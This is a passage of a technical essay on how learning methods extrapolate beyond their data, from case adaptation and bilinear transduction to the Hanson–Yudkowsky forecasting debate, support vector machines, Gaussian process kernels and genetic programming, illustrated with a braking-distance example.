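In the braking data, the prediction depends heavily on that knowledge. For a car at speed 10, the nearest stored case has speed 4 and distance 16. Without adaptation, the prediction is 16. If we assume that distance grows in proportion to speed, we multiply 16 by 10/4 and get 40. If we assume that it grows with the square of speed, we multiply by (10/4)² and get 100. The retrieved case is the same each time, so any justification for predicting 100 has to come from the adaptation rule.

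The stored case still supplies the grip of the particular road, which the square rule lacks because it only describes how distance changes with speed on any road. Suppose we have a single reading from the wet road, a distance of 8 at speed 2. Speed 10 is five times as fast, so adapting the case with the square rule gives 8 × 5² = 200, which is correct.

### Reusing differences between cases

People wrote CHEF's adaptation rules by hand, but a learner can also look for such rules by comparing stored training cases with one another. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this called bilinear transduction. During training, the learner receives one example, called the anchor, and the difference between the anchor's input and a second example's input. It learns to predict the second example's output. When a new input lies outside the training range,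 the method picks an anchor whose difference from the new input resembles a difference between two training examples.

Speed 6 is 2 more than the stored speed 4, and speeds 0 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 4 also differ by 2. The anchor (4) and the difference (2) both appear in the training data, but their combination is new.

Even when the difference and the anchor are both familiar, a function could do anything at a new combination of them, so the method restricts how they combine. One network turns the difference into a list of numbers, another turns the anchor into a list of the same length, and the prediction is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose each list has one entry, so the prediction is one number for the difference times one number for the anchor. If the training outputs are 1, 2 and 4 at inputs 0, 1 and 2, going up by 2 from anchor 0 multiplies the output by 4. Going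 up by 2 from anchor 2 must then also multiply the output by 4, so the prediction at input 4 is 16, which is right if the output doubles with each step.

Netanyahu and colleagues proved that this works under three conditions. The true function must have the product form, the training pairs must cover enough combinations of anchors and differences, and the lists must vary in all their entries, so that none is redundant. If the training error is also small enough, then

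new error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64·M⁴/σ⁴)

Here κ measures how poorly the training pairs cover the combinations needed, M is the largest size of the true outputs, and σ is smaller when some entries of the lists hardly vary. With κ = 2 and M three times σ, the multiplier is above 20,000, so the guarantee is useful only if the training error is tiny.

The braking law has the product form, with three entries per list. If the anchor speed is a and the difference is Δ, the distance is (a + Δ)² = a²·1 + 2a·Δ + 1·Δ². But no two training speeds differ by more than 4, so from anchor 4 the method can reach speed 8 at most, and speed 10 is out of range. In tests on functions of one input, predictions were accurate only up to a distance beyond the training range about equal to the range's width. The method did well on functions with repeating waves, including one whose waves grew in height. It did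 much worse on a polynomial, which suggests that the networks can fail to find the right form even when a function has it.

Netanyahu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. One robot learned from demonstrations to push an object to goals on one side of a table, and was then tested on goals on the other side. Its average final error was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary network. A network that received the anchor and the difference but lacked the product form had an error of 0.16, so the product form accounted for much of the gain. In another task, a robot trained on striking balls with masses between 60 and 130 and was tested on masses between 5 and 15. Its error was about 0.15, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network and 0.11 for an expert. On the easier task of reaching for a goal, a plain linear model did as well as the method.

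Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, applied the method to materials and molecules. They held out the 5 per cent with the highest values of a property such as stiffness and trained on the rest. The method therefore had to predict values higher than any in the training set, which no average of neighbours can do. The chemical compositions might still resemble those in the training set.

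To predict how strongly the compound B₄ReU resists compression, the method selected BiHoPd as its anchor. These two compounds differ in nearly the same way as two training compounds, B₄ReTh and BiDyPd. B₄ReU has uranium where B₄ReTh has thorium, and BiHoPd has holmium where BiDyPd has dysprosium. Each substituted element is from the same part of the periodic table as the one it replaces. Segal and colleagues assume that similar changes in composition lead to similar changes in properties, whereas chemists have long assumed that similar materials have similar properties.

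Segal and colleagues' method had the lowest average error in 10 of 12 tasks on solid materials, though sometimes by a very small margin. For resistance to compression in one database, its average error was 45.8 gigapascals, against 57.8 for the next best method. They also used the predictions to pick out the most promising materials, weighting the results to reflect how rare such materials are. In the same database, 60 per cent of the picks were correct, against 22 per cent for the next best method. But for stiffness under shear in another database, only 7 per cent were correct, about the same as for the other methods. Reusing differences can extend predictions past the highest stored value, but the gain varies widely between properties.

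### How people continue a curve

In 1997, Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel studied whether people do more than recall the nearest example. Participants learned to predict one quantity from another by guessing and receiving feedback. The hidden relation was linear, exponential or quadratic. Participants then made predictions without feedback for inputs outside the training range.

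A model that only associated inputs with stored outputs could match how people learned but not how they extrapolated, because people gave answers beyond those they had learned. DeLosh and his co-authors therefore proposed a model that retrieves the nearest stored example and continues from it along the local slope. Their model is close to locally weighted regression, and on the braking data it would predict about 58 at speed 10. People in the experiment made a similar error. They extrapolated the straight line almost perfectly and the two curves reasonably well, but their extensions of the curves were too straight.

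Tom Griffiths, Chris Lucas, Joseph Williams and Michael Kalish explained these results in 2008 with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the modeller defines by specifying how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are related. Their model gave straight lines, especially rising ones, a high probability before any data, and more complicated curves a low one. It reproduced both which functions people find harder to learn and their bias towards straight lines when extrapolating.

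Psychologists had long debated whether people learn such relations as rules or by similarity to stored examples. Griffiths and his colleagues pointed out that the same calculation can be described either way. The best straight line through the five braking readings is the rule y = 4x − 2, which gives 38 at speed 10. We get the same 38 by multiplying the stored distances 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 by −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1 and 1.8, and adding the results. A method that combines stored examples can therefore make the same extrapolations as a formula, if its weights are the ones the formula implies. We can learn from the experiments which predictions people make, but not which description fits what happens in the brain.

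### When cases outweigh rules

The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler combined case-based and rule-based reasoning in a single model in 2013. The model can be applied to a series of 20 cars that approach a wall one after another, where we predict before each car's turn whether it will stop in time. A conjecture is any claim about the series that could turn out to be false. "Car 16 will do the same as car 3" is a case-based conjecture, and "every car slower than 2.8 will stop" is a rule. A complete list of what all 20 cars will do is also a conjecture. The reasoner gives every conjecture a weight in advance, drops those that the observations contradict, and predicts the outcome with the most total weight among the conjectures that remain.

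Suppose the reasoner puts half the weight on complete lists and, knowing nothing about the cars, spreads it evenly over all of them. It divides the other half equally among the 190 possible pairs of cars. After 15 cars, only one list in 2¹⁵ is still compatible with the observations, so the lists' total weight falls to about 0.000015. Fifteen of the pairs compare car 16 with an earlier car, and their total weight is about 0.039, more than 2,500 times that of the lists.

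The proof uses the same count. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the series, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the length. An open-minded reasoner can therefore give each history only a minute weight, but can give each pair much more. As the series gets longer, a reasoner who doesn't know how the data arise will come to rely on cases.

This changes if the reasoner gives substantial weight to a true rule. A rule with a weight of 0.1 keeps that weight as long as it never fails, and by car 16 it outweighs the 15 comparisons combined. The reasoner may also follow a false rule for a while. If the outcomes are random and there are many rules, some will fit by luck, and the reasoner may follow one until it fails, return to past cases, and later adopt another.

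The model determines which conjectures guide a prediction, but the prediction may still be inaccurate. Its case-based conjectures only predict that an earlier outcome will happen again, so the reasoner needs a rule to predict an outcome that has never occurred.

### Similar cases or known causes?

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how to predict an event without precedent, the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Hanson compared it to four earlier events after which growth became much faster: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Judging by their timing, he thought another was perhaps already due, and that the economy might then take between a week and a month to double.

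In the exchange that followed Hanson's *Friendliness Factors* (2008), Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating a trend after its causes change. Human engineers had produced decades of steady improvement in computer chips. If they thought a million times faster, progress should speed up, although he couldn't say by how much. He did accept predicting from past cases when the causes stay the same, as when planners estimate a project's length from similar projects. When he asked how surprised Hanson would be if the pattern of growth failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, so he was not relying on the pattern very heavily.

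Hanson also rejected the contrast between surface similarities and deep causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson (2008) argued that which features matter depends on the question. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures. This doesn't affect how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit, but it matters if we want to hang one of them on a wall. He thought research on economic growth had already identified the relevant features of events like these.

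Yudkowsky replied that someone has to choose those features, and that a good choice already depends on knowledge of causes. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared two ways of predicting that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock. One is to place him among the people who have died after drinking it. The other is to use what we know about how such molecules behave to work out that a chemical in hemlock will disrupt the connection between his nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen that happen.

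The second prediction also relies on similarity, since it assumes that the molecules in Socrates behave like those in other experiments. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that a causal model can predict something new if its parts are similar enough to known parts and only their arrangement is new. He and Hanson therefore disagreed mainly about which past cases to use. Hanson compared whole events, while Yudkowsky wanted to compare the parts and work out what they would do together. Yudkowsky's approach works better when the parts are well known, as they are in chemistry, but nobody in 2008 knew the parts of a future AI that well.

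One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows the difficulty. Earlier that year he had criticised people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it resembled the brain. He was right that one shared feature doesn't guarantee another, but neural networks later became the basis of the most capable AI systems.

*Gears vs Behavior* gives a simpler example of why knowing the parts helps, using a box of gears with a crank that people have only turned by hand. If someone attaches a motor, a model fitted to the box's past behaviour has to extrapolate to speeds it has no data for, while a person who knows the gears can still work out what will happen. That person can also predict the effect of a switch that nobody has used. Knowing the gears has limits too, because at a high enough speed they may slip or break, and a description of how they mesh won't cover that.

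The argument resumed in 2009, when Yudkowsky discussed nearest-neighbour averages as a way to learn from noisy moral intuitions without forcing them into a simple formula. In the online discussion that followed, a reader asked how such methods could handle cases far from any data. One participant answered that they do so well only if the curve is flat there, and that predicting unseen cases requires a model of the causes, built from separate parts. Another replied that formulas with a fixed set of constants extrapolate no better, and arguably worse, because they make strong assumptions where there are no data to support them, and advised collecting more data instead.

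The braking examples support both. The formula y = a·x² predicts the distance at speed 10 correctly, while the nearest neighbour's prediction is 84 too low. But the polynomial that passes through the faulty reading predicts a distance 472.5 too high, so using the wrong formula gives a much larger error than using no formula.

As a compromise, a third participant suggested using methods such as Gaussian processes, which give a wide range of possible values far from the data. This makes the uncertainty visible, but the width of the range still depends on assumptions about the curve.

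The defenders of formulas could also point to general relativity, which predicted black holes before astronomers had found any. The participant who advised against extrapolating answered that deriving a consequence from a well-supported theory differs from extending a trend, but conceded that the difference is one of degree.

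## Does a support vector machine do more than compare a new case with stored ones?

A support vector machine (SVM) predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the new case and some of its training examples. Domingos therefore groups SVMs with nearest-neighbour methods in *The Master Algorithm*, a 2015 book for general readers. But Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the method with colleagues at Bell Labs, started from a question in learning theory rather than from similarity. He asked which straight line will predict new cases best when many lines separate two groups of examples.

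### The line with the widest margin

Suppose four cars approach a wall, each described by (speed, load). The cars at (1,0) and (1,1) stop in time, while the cars at (3,3) and (4,3) hit the wall. An SVM separates the two groups with the line that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, and the distance from the line to those examples is called the margin. Here the closest cars on opposite sides are (1,1) and (3,3), so the line passes halfway between them, where speed + load = 4.

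Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, write the rule as f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one number per feature and w·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The label y is +1 for cars that stop and −1 for cars that don't, and the model predicts a stop when f is positive. We can scale w and b so that f equals +1 or −1 at the nearest examples. The empty strip between the groups is then 2/|w| wide, where |w| is the length of w, so the widest strip comes from the shortest w:

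minimise ½|w|², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

For the four cars, w is (−½, −½) and b is 2. The rule gives +1 at (1,1) and −1 at (3,3), and the strip is about 2.8 units wide.

The same problem has another form, called the dual, with one unknown weight αᵢ per example instead of one per feature:

maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ Σ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

An example beyond the edge of the strip has no influence on the line and gets a weight of zero. The others, here (1,1) and (3,3), are the support vectors. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, they must have the same weight α. The expression then reduces to 2α − 4α², which is largest at α = ¼. Adding up the weighted examples gives w = ¼(1,1) − ¼(3,3) = (−½, −½), as before.

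If we delete the car at (1,0) and train again, the line doesn't move, and the model still classifies that car correctly. Only deleting a support vector can lead to a mistake. So the expected error rate on new cases from the same source is at most the expected share of training examples that are support vectors. For our four cars that share is a half, which guarantees nothing better than guessing, but Cortes and Vapnik report a share as low as 3 per cent in a real problem. The number of features doesn't appear in this bound. A wide margin limits the rule's flexibility, as measured by its VC dimension, even when there are more features than examples.

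Real groups usually overlap, so no line separates them perfectly. Finding the line with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable in general, so Cortes and Vapnik penalised the size of the violations instead of their number. In the usual modern version of this "soft margin", the learner minimises ½|w|² + C·Σ ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is how far example i falls short of the required margin and C is set by the user. In the dual, the only change is that no weight can exceed C, which stops a single odd example from dominating the result.

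### From lines to curves

The dual uses the examples only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik replaced these products with a kernel K(u,v), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The prediction becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

where each αᵢ now includes the label and can be negative.

For a single input such as speed, one possible kernel is K(u,v) = (1 + uv)². This expands to 1 + 2uv + u²v², which is the dot product of (1, √2u, u²) and (1, √2v, v²). The SVM therefore works as if it had received the square of each speed as an extra feature. A flat boundary in the enlarged space is a curve in the original one. Cortes and Vapnik note that with 200 features and a polynomial of degree 4 or 5, the enlarged space may have a billion dimensions. The kernel gives the same dot products without computing the coordinates in that space.

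Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(u,v) = exp(−γ(u − v)²). It equals 1 when the two inputs are the same and falls towards zero as they move apart. A larger width parameter γ makes it fall faster.

### Two kernels and five readings

Support vector regression predicts a number instead of a label. It fits the flattest curve, meaning the one with the shortest w, that passes within ε of the data. Errors smaller than ε carry no penalty, and larger ones add a penalty of C for each unit beyond ε. Examples less than ε from the curve get a weight of zero.

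With ε = 0.1, C = 10 and the kernel (1 + uv)², the five braking readings give

f(x) = 0.04375·K(x,0) − 0.1375·K(x,2) + 0.09375·K(x,4) − 0.1

The readings at speeds 1 and 3 lie inside the band, so the model doesn't use them to make predictions. At speed 10, the kernel values for the other three readings are 1, 441 and 1,681, and the prediction is 96.9. Narrowing the band to ε = 0.01 raises the prediction to 99.7. With a Gaussian kernel (γ = 1) and the original settings, the model keeps all five readings.

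| Speed | Law y = x² | Polynomial kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.34 | 5.91 |
| 5 | 25 | 24.65 | 9.94 |
| 6 | 36 | 35.30 | 6.57 |
| 10 | 100 | 96.90 | 6.39 |

At speed 10, the nearest reading is 6 units away and has a Gaussian similarity of e⁻³⁶, or about 0.0000000000000002. The other similarities are even smaller, so the prediction is effectively the constant b = 6.39, as it would be at speed 1,000. Although the readings rise more and more steeply, the curve turns back towards b just after the last one, and a nearest-neighbour prediction of 16 is closer to the truth. A smaller γ delays this return to b but can't prevent it.

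Both models use the same learner and settings, and both match all five readings to within 0.1. The difference at speed 10 comes from the kernel, which the user normally chooses before seeing the data. One could instead choose the kernel by training on speeds 0 to 3 and testing at speed 4. The polynomial kernel would do better, because it predicts about 15.5 there and the Gaussian kernel predicts less than 9. But the kernel K(u,v) = r(u)·r(v), built from the rival braking law r(x) = x² − 0.0033·P, would pass the same test.

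### Is it a refined nearest-neighbour method?

Domingos divides machine-learning researchers into five tribes and puts SVMs among the "analogizers", who learn by judging similarity. On this view, an SVM assigns a new case to the positive class if, on a weighted average, it looks more like the positive examples than the negative ones. Unlike a nearest-neighbour method, an SVM keeps only the examples that determine the boundary between classes, and it draws that boundary smoothly. Domingos expects that SVM researchers might object to the grouping.

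*The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) showed that a method that relies on nearby examples can need many of them to learn even a simple pattern. The prediction of a Gaussian SVM with k support vectors can change sign at most 2k times along any straight line through the inputs. Suppose a road alternates between dry and icy stretches, changing 1,000 times, and the SVM must predict from the position whether the road is icy. It needs at least 500 support vectors, and so at least 500 training examples, even if every stretch is ten metres long and a person would see the pattern after a few.

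Their other example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so every string's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Bengio and his co-authors proved that a Gaussian SVM needs at least 2^(d−1) support vectors, half the number of possible strings, to label all strings of d digits correctly. With 20 digits, it would need at least 524,288 examples, though a few lines of code can do the same task by counting the ones. With fewer examples, an SVM may learn something like the opposite of parity on the strings it hasn't seen.

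The theorem assumes Gaussians of one fixed width, centred on the strings themselves. If the centres could be anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians along the line from the all-zeros string to the all-ones string would be enough, because the distance from each centre to a string would depend only on how many ones the string has. But an SVM can place its centres only on training examples. Bengio and colleagues conjectured a similar limit for other local kernels, which give distant examples almost no weight.

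The polynomial kernel isn't local, and it is hard to call it a measure of similarity. It gives speeds 4 and 10 a score of 1,681, but gives speed 4 only 289 when compared with itself. The reading at speed 2 also has a negative weight in the braking prediction, which couldn't happen in an average of neighbours. If we multiply out the whole sum, we get 0.95x² + 0.2x − 0.1 and no longer need the stored readings, whereas the Gaussian model needs its support vectors for every prediction.

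I think Domingos's description therefore fits SVMs with local kernels but not SVMs in general. With a polynomial kernel, an SVM fits a formula that is merely written as a sum over examples. Unlike nearest neighbours, even a Gaussian SVM chooses all its weights together to make the margin as wide as possible. According to Domingos, maximizing the margin is why an SVM can have infinitely many parameters without overfitting.

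### Thousands of words, thousands of genes

Joachims's *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998) tested whether these refinements matter in practice. The task was to assign documents to categories, using each distinct word stem as a feature. One collection had 9,603 Reuters news stories for training and 3,299 for testing, with 90 topics and 9,962 features. The other had 20,000 medical abstracts, half of them for training, with 23 categories of disease and 15,561 features.

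Joachims scored each method at the point where precision (the share of its assignments that were right) equalled recall (the share of correct assignments it found). On the medical abstracts, a Gaussian SVM scored 66.0 and a nearest-neighbour method 59.1, and the SVM was ahead in all 23 categories. On the news stories, the SVM scored 86.4 and beat nearest neighbours on 63 of 90 topics and tied on 19. The comparison gave the older methods an advantage, because Joachims reported them at whichever settings did best on the test set but chose the SVM's settings using only the training data.

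He attributed the result to text having very few irrelevant words. A simple classifier that used only the least informative words still did much better than chance. On the news stories, nearest neighbours did best with just 1,000 selected words, while the SVM could use all the words without overfitting.

The choice of kernel hardly mattered here. Polynomial kernels scored 65.9 and 86.0, almost the same as the Gaussian, although the two kinds of kernel gave predictions that differed by 90 units for the car at speed 10. The training and test documents came from the same collections, so new documents were usually close enough to old ones for a local kernel to work.

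The advantage of SVMs over nearest neighbours is less clear for gene-activity data. According to *A comprehensive comparison of random forests and support vector machines* (Statnikov, Wang and Aliferis, 2008), the literature at the time suggested that SVMs were among the best methods for classifying cancers from such data. *Instance-based concept learning from multiclass DNA microarray data* (Berrar, Bradbury and Dubitzky, 2006) compared SVMs with nearest neighbours on three data sets, each with far more genes than samples.

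| Data set | SVM accuracy | Distance-weighted nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| NCI60 | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| ALL | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| GCM | 75.8% | 74.4% |

The largest gap was on NCI60, with 31 errors against 41 over ten random splits of the data. Berrar and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for the overlap between such splits, and found no significant difference between the two methods. Both studies are good evidence that SVMs generalise to new cases with thousands of features from the same source, but neither tested them on data from another source.

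### Kernels that continue a pattern

A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, predicts in almost the same way as an SVM. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for when the average function is zero before any data. The central prediction is Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the weights αᵢ solve (K + σ²I)α = y. Here K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the measurement errors. Unlike an SVM, a Gaussian process has no margin, and normally every example keeps some weight.

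A Gaussian process with a local kernel has the same difficulty far from its data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) states that the prediction returns to the mean function, the curve the user assumed before seeing any data, while the range of uncertainty around it grows to its original size. At speed 10, a model with a mean of zero would predict a stopping distance of about zero, but the wide range would at least show that this prediction was very uncertain.

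Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, wanted kernels that could find a pattern and carry it on. They considered stationary kernels, which depend only on the gap τ between two inputs. By a theorem of Salomon Bochner, every such kernel is a mixture of waves. The Gaussian kernel concentrates on frequencies near zero, so Wilson and Adams used a mixture that can include any frequency:

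k(τ) = Σ w·exp(−2π²τ²v)·cos(2πτμ)

Each term in the sum has its own weight w, frequency μ and fading rate v. If the inputs are months and μ is 1/12, the cosine is 1 for two Januaries ten years apart and −1 for a January and a July. A distant case can therefore count as similar if v is small. The learner sets w, μ and v to the values that make the training data most probable, with an automatic penalty for unnecessary terms.

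Wilson and Adams trained this model on 200 monthly measurements of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii and predicted the next 301 months, about 25 years. Its mean squared error was 9.5, against 1,200 for a Gaussian kernel, so typical errors were about 3 and 35 parts per million. The true values stayed inside the model's 95 per cent range throughout. In the region of the training data, all the kernels made nearly identical predictions. Wilson and Adams also used the model to predict four years of airline passenger numbers from the previous eight. Its mean squared error was 460, compared with 43,000 for the Gaussian kernel and 4,200 for the best of the standard kernels.

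In another test, they cut a gap nine units wide out of the middle of an oscillating curve and had the model fill it in. Although this was interpolation, the standard kernels made reasonable predictions only within half a unit of the data and missed the pattern in the rest of the gap. The new kernel reconstructed the missing section almost perfectly. Distance from the examples mattered more than whether the missing inputs lay inside the training range.

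The method works by finding repetition, and it represents even growth as part of a repeating wave. In the airline model, the rising trend is a wave with a frequency of about 0.00148 per month, or one cycle in 56 years. Far enough ahead, the forecast would turn downwards, and it would eventually fade to the mean. Wilson and Adams also acknowledge that if every possible kernel were equally probable, we could learn practically nothing from a single series of data about which one is right, which recalls Wolpert's theorems. They learn more by assuming that the kernel is stationary, which the kernel (1 + uv)² is not.

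*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes standard stationary kernels as poorly suited to extrapolation and proposes learning the relation between inputs from earlier series of the same kind. One use is predicting a machine-learning model's final performance from its first few rounds of training. To do the same for braking, we would need records of other cars from speed 0 to 10, which would show how the distance at 10 tends to vary with the distances at lower speeds. The new car's record would still stop at speed 4, but the learner would have data on higher speeds from the other cars.

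Without such records, the assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject. *Provable and scalable quantum Gaussian processes for quantum learning* (2026) reports an experiment on quantum systems in which 15 training points in a narrow region were enough for interpolation. The model could not extrapolate with a kernel whose similarity values quickly fell to near zero as points got farther apart, but it extrapolated accurately with a kernel based on the right family of quantum operations.

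The necessary knowledge can also go into the mean function. *GPatt* (2013), a follow-up to the *Wilson and Adams* kernels, places all the inductive biases of a Gaussian process in its kernel, but that is true only if the mean is constant. For data on atomic nuclei, *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that a physics-based mean function mattered most for extrapolation, more than the kernel. Without it, the predictions went badly wrong outside the data, though the model's own error estimates also grew. If we chose y = x² as the mean function for the braking data, a Gaussian kernel would give 100 at speed 10, but we would have supplied the answer ourselves.

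### How much harder is extrapolation?

Even with a suitable kernel, extrapolation usually takes more data. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived a formula for the average error when training and test inputs follow different distributions. Kernel regression minimises squared errors plus a penalty on complicated functions and, like a support vector machine, predicts from a weighted sum of kernel values. It also describes very wide neural networks well.

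Their method splits the kernel into component functions that are uncorrelated over the training inputs. Each component has a strength η, which is larger if the kernel favours it and the training inputs show it clearly. After P examples, the model has on average recovered a share Pη/(Pη + κ) of each component of the true function, where κ depends on the kernel, the penalty and P. This share is half when Pη equals κ, and 90 per cent when Pη is nine times κ. The effect of a distribution shift depends on how large the poorly learned components are among the new inputs, and on how much they overlap there.

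A shift can therefore increase the error or reduce it, as when the test consists mostly of easy images. Canatar and his co-authors took 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines and used the formula to change how often each appeared in the test. One set of frequencies gave lower errors than an unchanged test, and another gave higher errors. Experiments with kernel regression and neural networks agreed with the predictions.

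For a linear function of several inputs, they found that the error grows in proportion to the variance of the test inputs, so doubling the inputs' standard deviation quadruples the error. If the function depends on an input that never varied during training, some error remains no matter how many training examples there are. This would happen if every car in the training data were empty and the new cars carried loads.

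They also trained a model on a short stretch of a repeating curve, using a kernel made of waves. The model matched the curve within that stretch when it had as many examples as the kernel had wave components. To continue the curve correctly beyond it, the model needed about 250 times as many. Different combinations of waves look nearly the same over a short stretch, so the model needs many more examples to tell them apart.

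The braking data give a similar figure. If we fit a quadratic curve by least squares to noisy readings at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the typical error of the curve's prediction at speed 2.5 is about 0.67 times the measurement error. At speed 10, it is about 16.8 times the measurement error. To predict as precisely at 10 as at 2.5, we would need roughly 630 times as many readings at the same five speeds.

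Canatar and colleagues used a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but their results closely match their simulations. Their formula gives the typical error for a particular function and a particular shift, whereas Ben-David and colleagues bound the worst-case error. But we have to supply the function and the shift ourselves. To calculate the error at speed 10, for example, we would already need to know how stopping distance depends on speed up to 10.

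## Does genetic programming find formulas that hold outside its data?

Genetic programming breeds programs or formulas and keeps those that do best on the data. It can produce electronic circuits that nobody could explain, but its most common use is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of examples. The support vector machine predicted 96.9 at speed 10 because we gave it a kernel with a square in it. Genetic programming starts with only simple building blocks, such as x, numbers and arithmetic operators, and has to build the square itself.

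### Breeding a formula

The program represents each formula as a tree. The tree for x·x has a multiplication sign at the top and two branches that each end in x, which makes three nodes.

The search starts from random trees, say 5, x − 2, x + x and x·3. The program measures the fitness of each, here by adding up its squared errors on the five braking readings. The totals are 179, 284, 74 and 24. It then selects parents, often by drawing a few formulas at random and taking the most accurate, so x + x and x·3 are the most likely parents. Crossover swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of the other. If the 3 in x·3 is swapped with an x in x + x, the children are x + 3, with an error of 109, and x·x, with an error of zero. At speed 10, x·x predicts 100. A mutation, which changes a node at random, could also have produced x·x by turning the 3 into an x.

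Longer formulas take more steps to evolve. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published the ancestry of one formula (*Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, 2009). Eleven mutations and two crossovers turned the random formula x + x − c − y, where c is a constant, into the equation of an ellipse, y·y + c·x·x. Some of the ancestors contained the useless term (x − x), and others contained (x + y − x), which simplifies to y.

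Useless pieces tend to accumulate in formulas, because they don't affect the error and crossover can cut through them without doing harm. Most searches therefore penalise size. Suppose the reading at speed 2 is 4.5 again. The formula x·x has three nodes and a squared error of 0.25, while the polynomial through all five readings has no error but needs 19 nodes. With a penalty of 0.05 per node, x·x has the lower total, 0.40 against 0.95. With a penalty of 0.01, the polynomial has the lower total, 0.19 against 0.28, and it predicts 572.5 at speed 10. The user has to choose the size of the penalty, which is part of the search's inductive bias.

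Many programs avoid this choice by reporting the most accurate formula of each size and letting the user pick one. De França and Kronberger (2025) object in *rEGGression* that such a list hides formulas that are almost as good. Their tool stores every formula a search has visited, so an expert can look for those containing a particular pattern. They also mention programs that return several formulas that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. If two of those formulas give 100 and 1,100 for speed 10, the user at least learns that the data don't determine the answer.

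### Right everywhere or wrong without limit

A nearest-neighbour method needs its stored readings for every prediction and never predicts more than 16. Once a search has found the formula x·x, we no longer need the readings to make predictions. If the formula is the true law, it is as accurate at speed 1,000 as at speed 2, but otherwise there is no limit to how wrong it can be. The formulas in this table all match the five original readings to within 0.02.

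| Formula | Nodes | Speed 10 | Speed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·x | 3 | 100 | 400 |
| x·x + 0.1/(10 − x) | 9 | no value | 399.99 |
| x·x + x¹²/10⁹ | 9 | 1,100 | about 4.1 million |
| x·x − 0.0033·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) | 23 | 0.2 | −5,740 |

The division causes large errors only when 10 − x is close to zero. At speed 9.999 that formula predicts about 200, but at speed 20 it is almost exactly right, so a test at a few distant speeds could easily miss the problem. Many programs use a "protected" division that returns a safe number instead of crashing, but that number may be far from the correct value. The twelfth-power term adds less than 0.02 at speed 4 but dominates its formula by speed 20.

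A penalty on size favours x·x over all its rivals here. But like any inductive bias, the penalty helps only if its assumption is right, in this case that the true law is short when written with the building blocks we supplied.

### Physical laws from a swinging pendulum

The best-known evidence that genetic programming can find true laws comes from *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009). Schmidt and Lipson used motion-tracking cameras to record weights on springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, whose second arm hangs from the first and can swing chaotically. They calculated velocities and accelerations from the positions, then searched for formulas such as the one for total energy, which stays constant as a pendulum swings if friction is negligible.

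Countless formulas stay constant without describing any motion. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a formula to predict how one variable changes relative to another. For example, the weight of a pendulum of length 5 might be x = 3 units to the side of the pivot and y = 4 units below it. If the weight swings slightly, x changes by 4/3 as much as y, in the opposite direction. At that point, the formula x² + y² rises at a rate of 8 per unit of y and 6 per unit of x, and 8/6 matches the measured ratio apart from its sign. The formula x + y gives a ratio of 1 and fails, while sin²x + cos²x doesn't change with either variable, so it gives no ratio.

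The search evolved 2,048 formulas at a time from addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine, with at most 128 operations in each. It produced about ten formulas of different sizes for every system, and Schmidt and Lipson chose among them by hand, looking for the size at which accuracy jumped. For the double pendulum this was 32 nodes. Formulas almost twice as long were only slightly more accurate, mostly because they added small terms that fitted the measurement errors. In every experiment, the formula at the jump was an exact law of physics. The search took a few minutes for a single weight on springs and 30 to 40 hours for the double pendulum, or seven to eight hours when Schmidt and Lipson started it with terms from the simpler systems.

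The laws the search found depended on the range of its data. When the double pendulum moved fast and chaotically, the search returned conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true at high speeds because gravity matters little. Slow swings yielded approximations that hold only for small angles. The search found the exact energy law when it had data from both kinds of motion. For the single pendulum, the data had to include swings of about 40 degrees to either side for the search to distinguish a sine or cosine from a simpler approximation.

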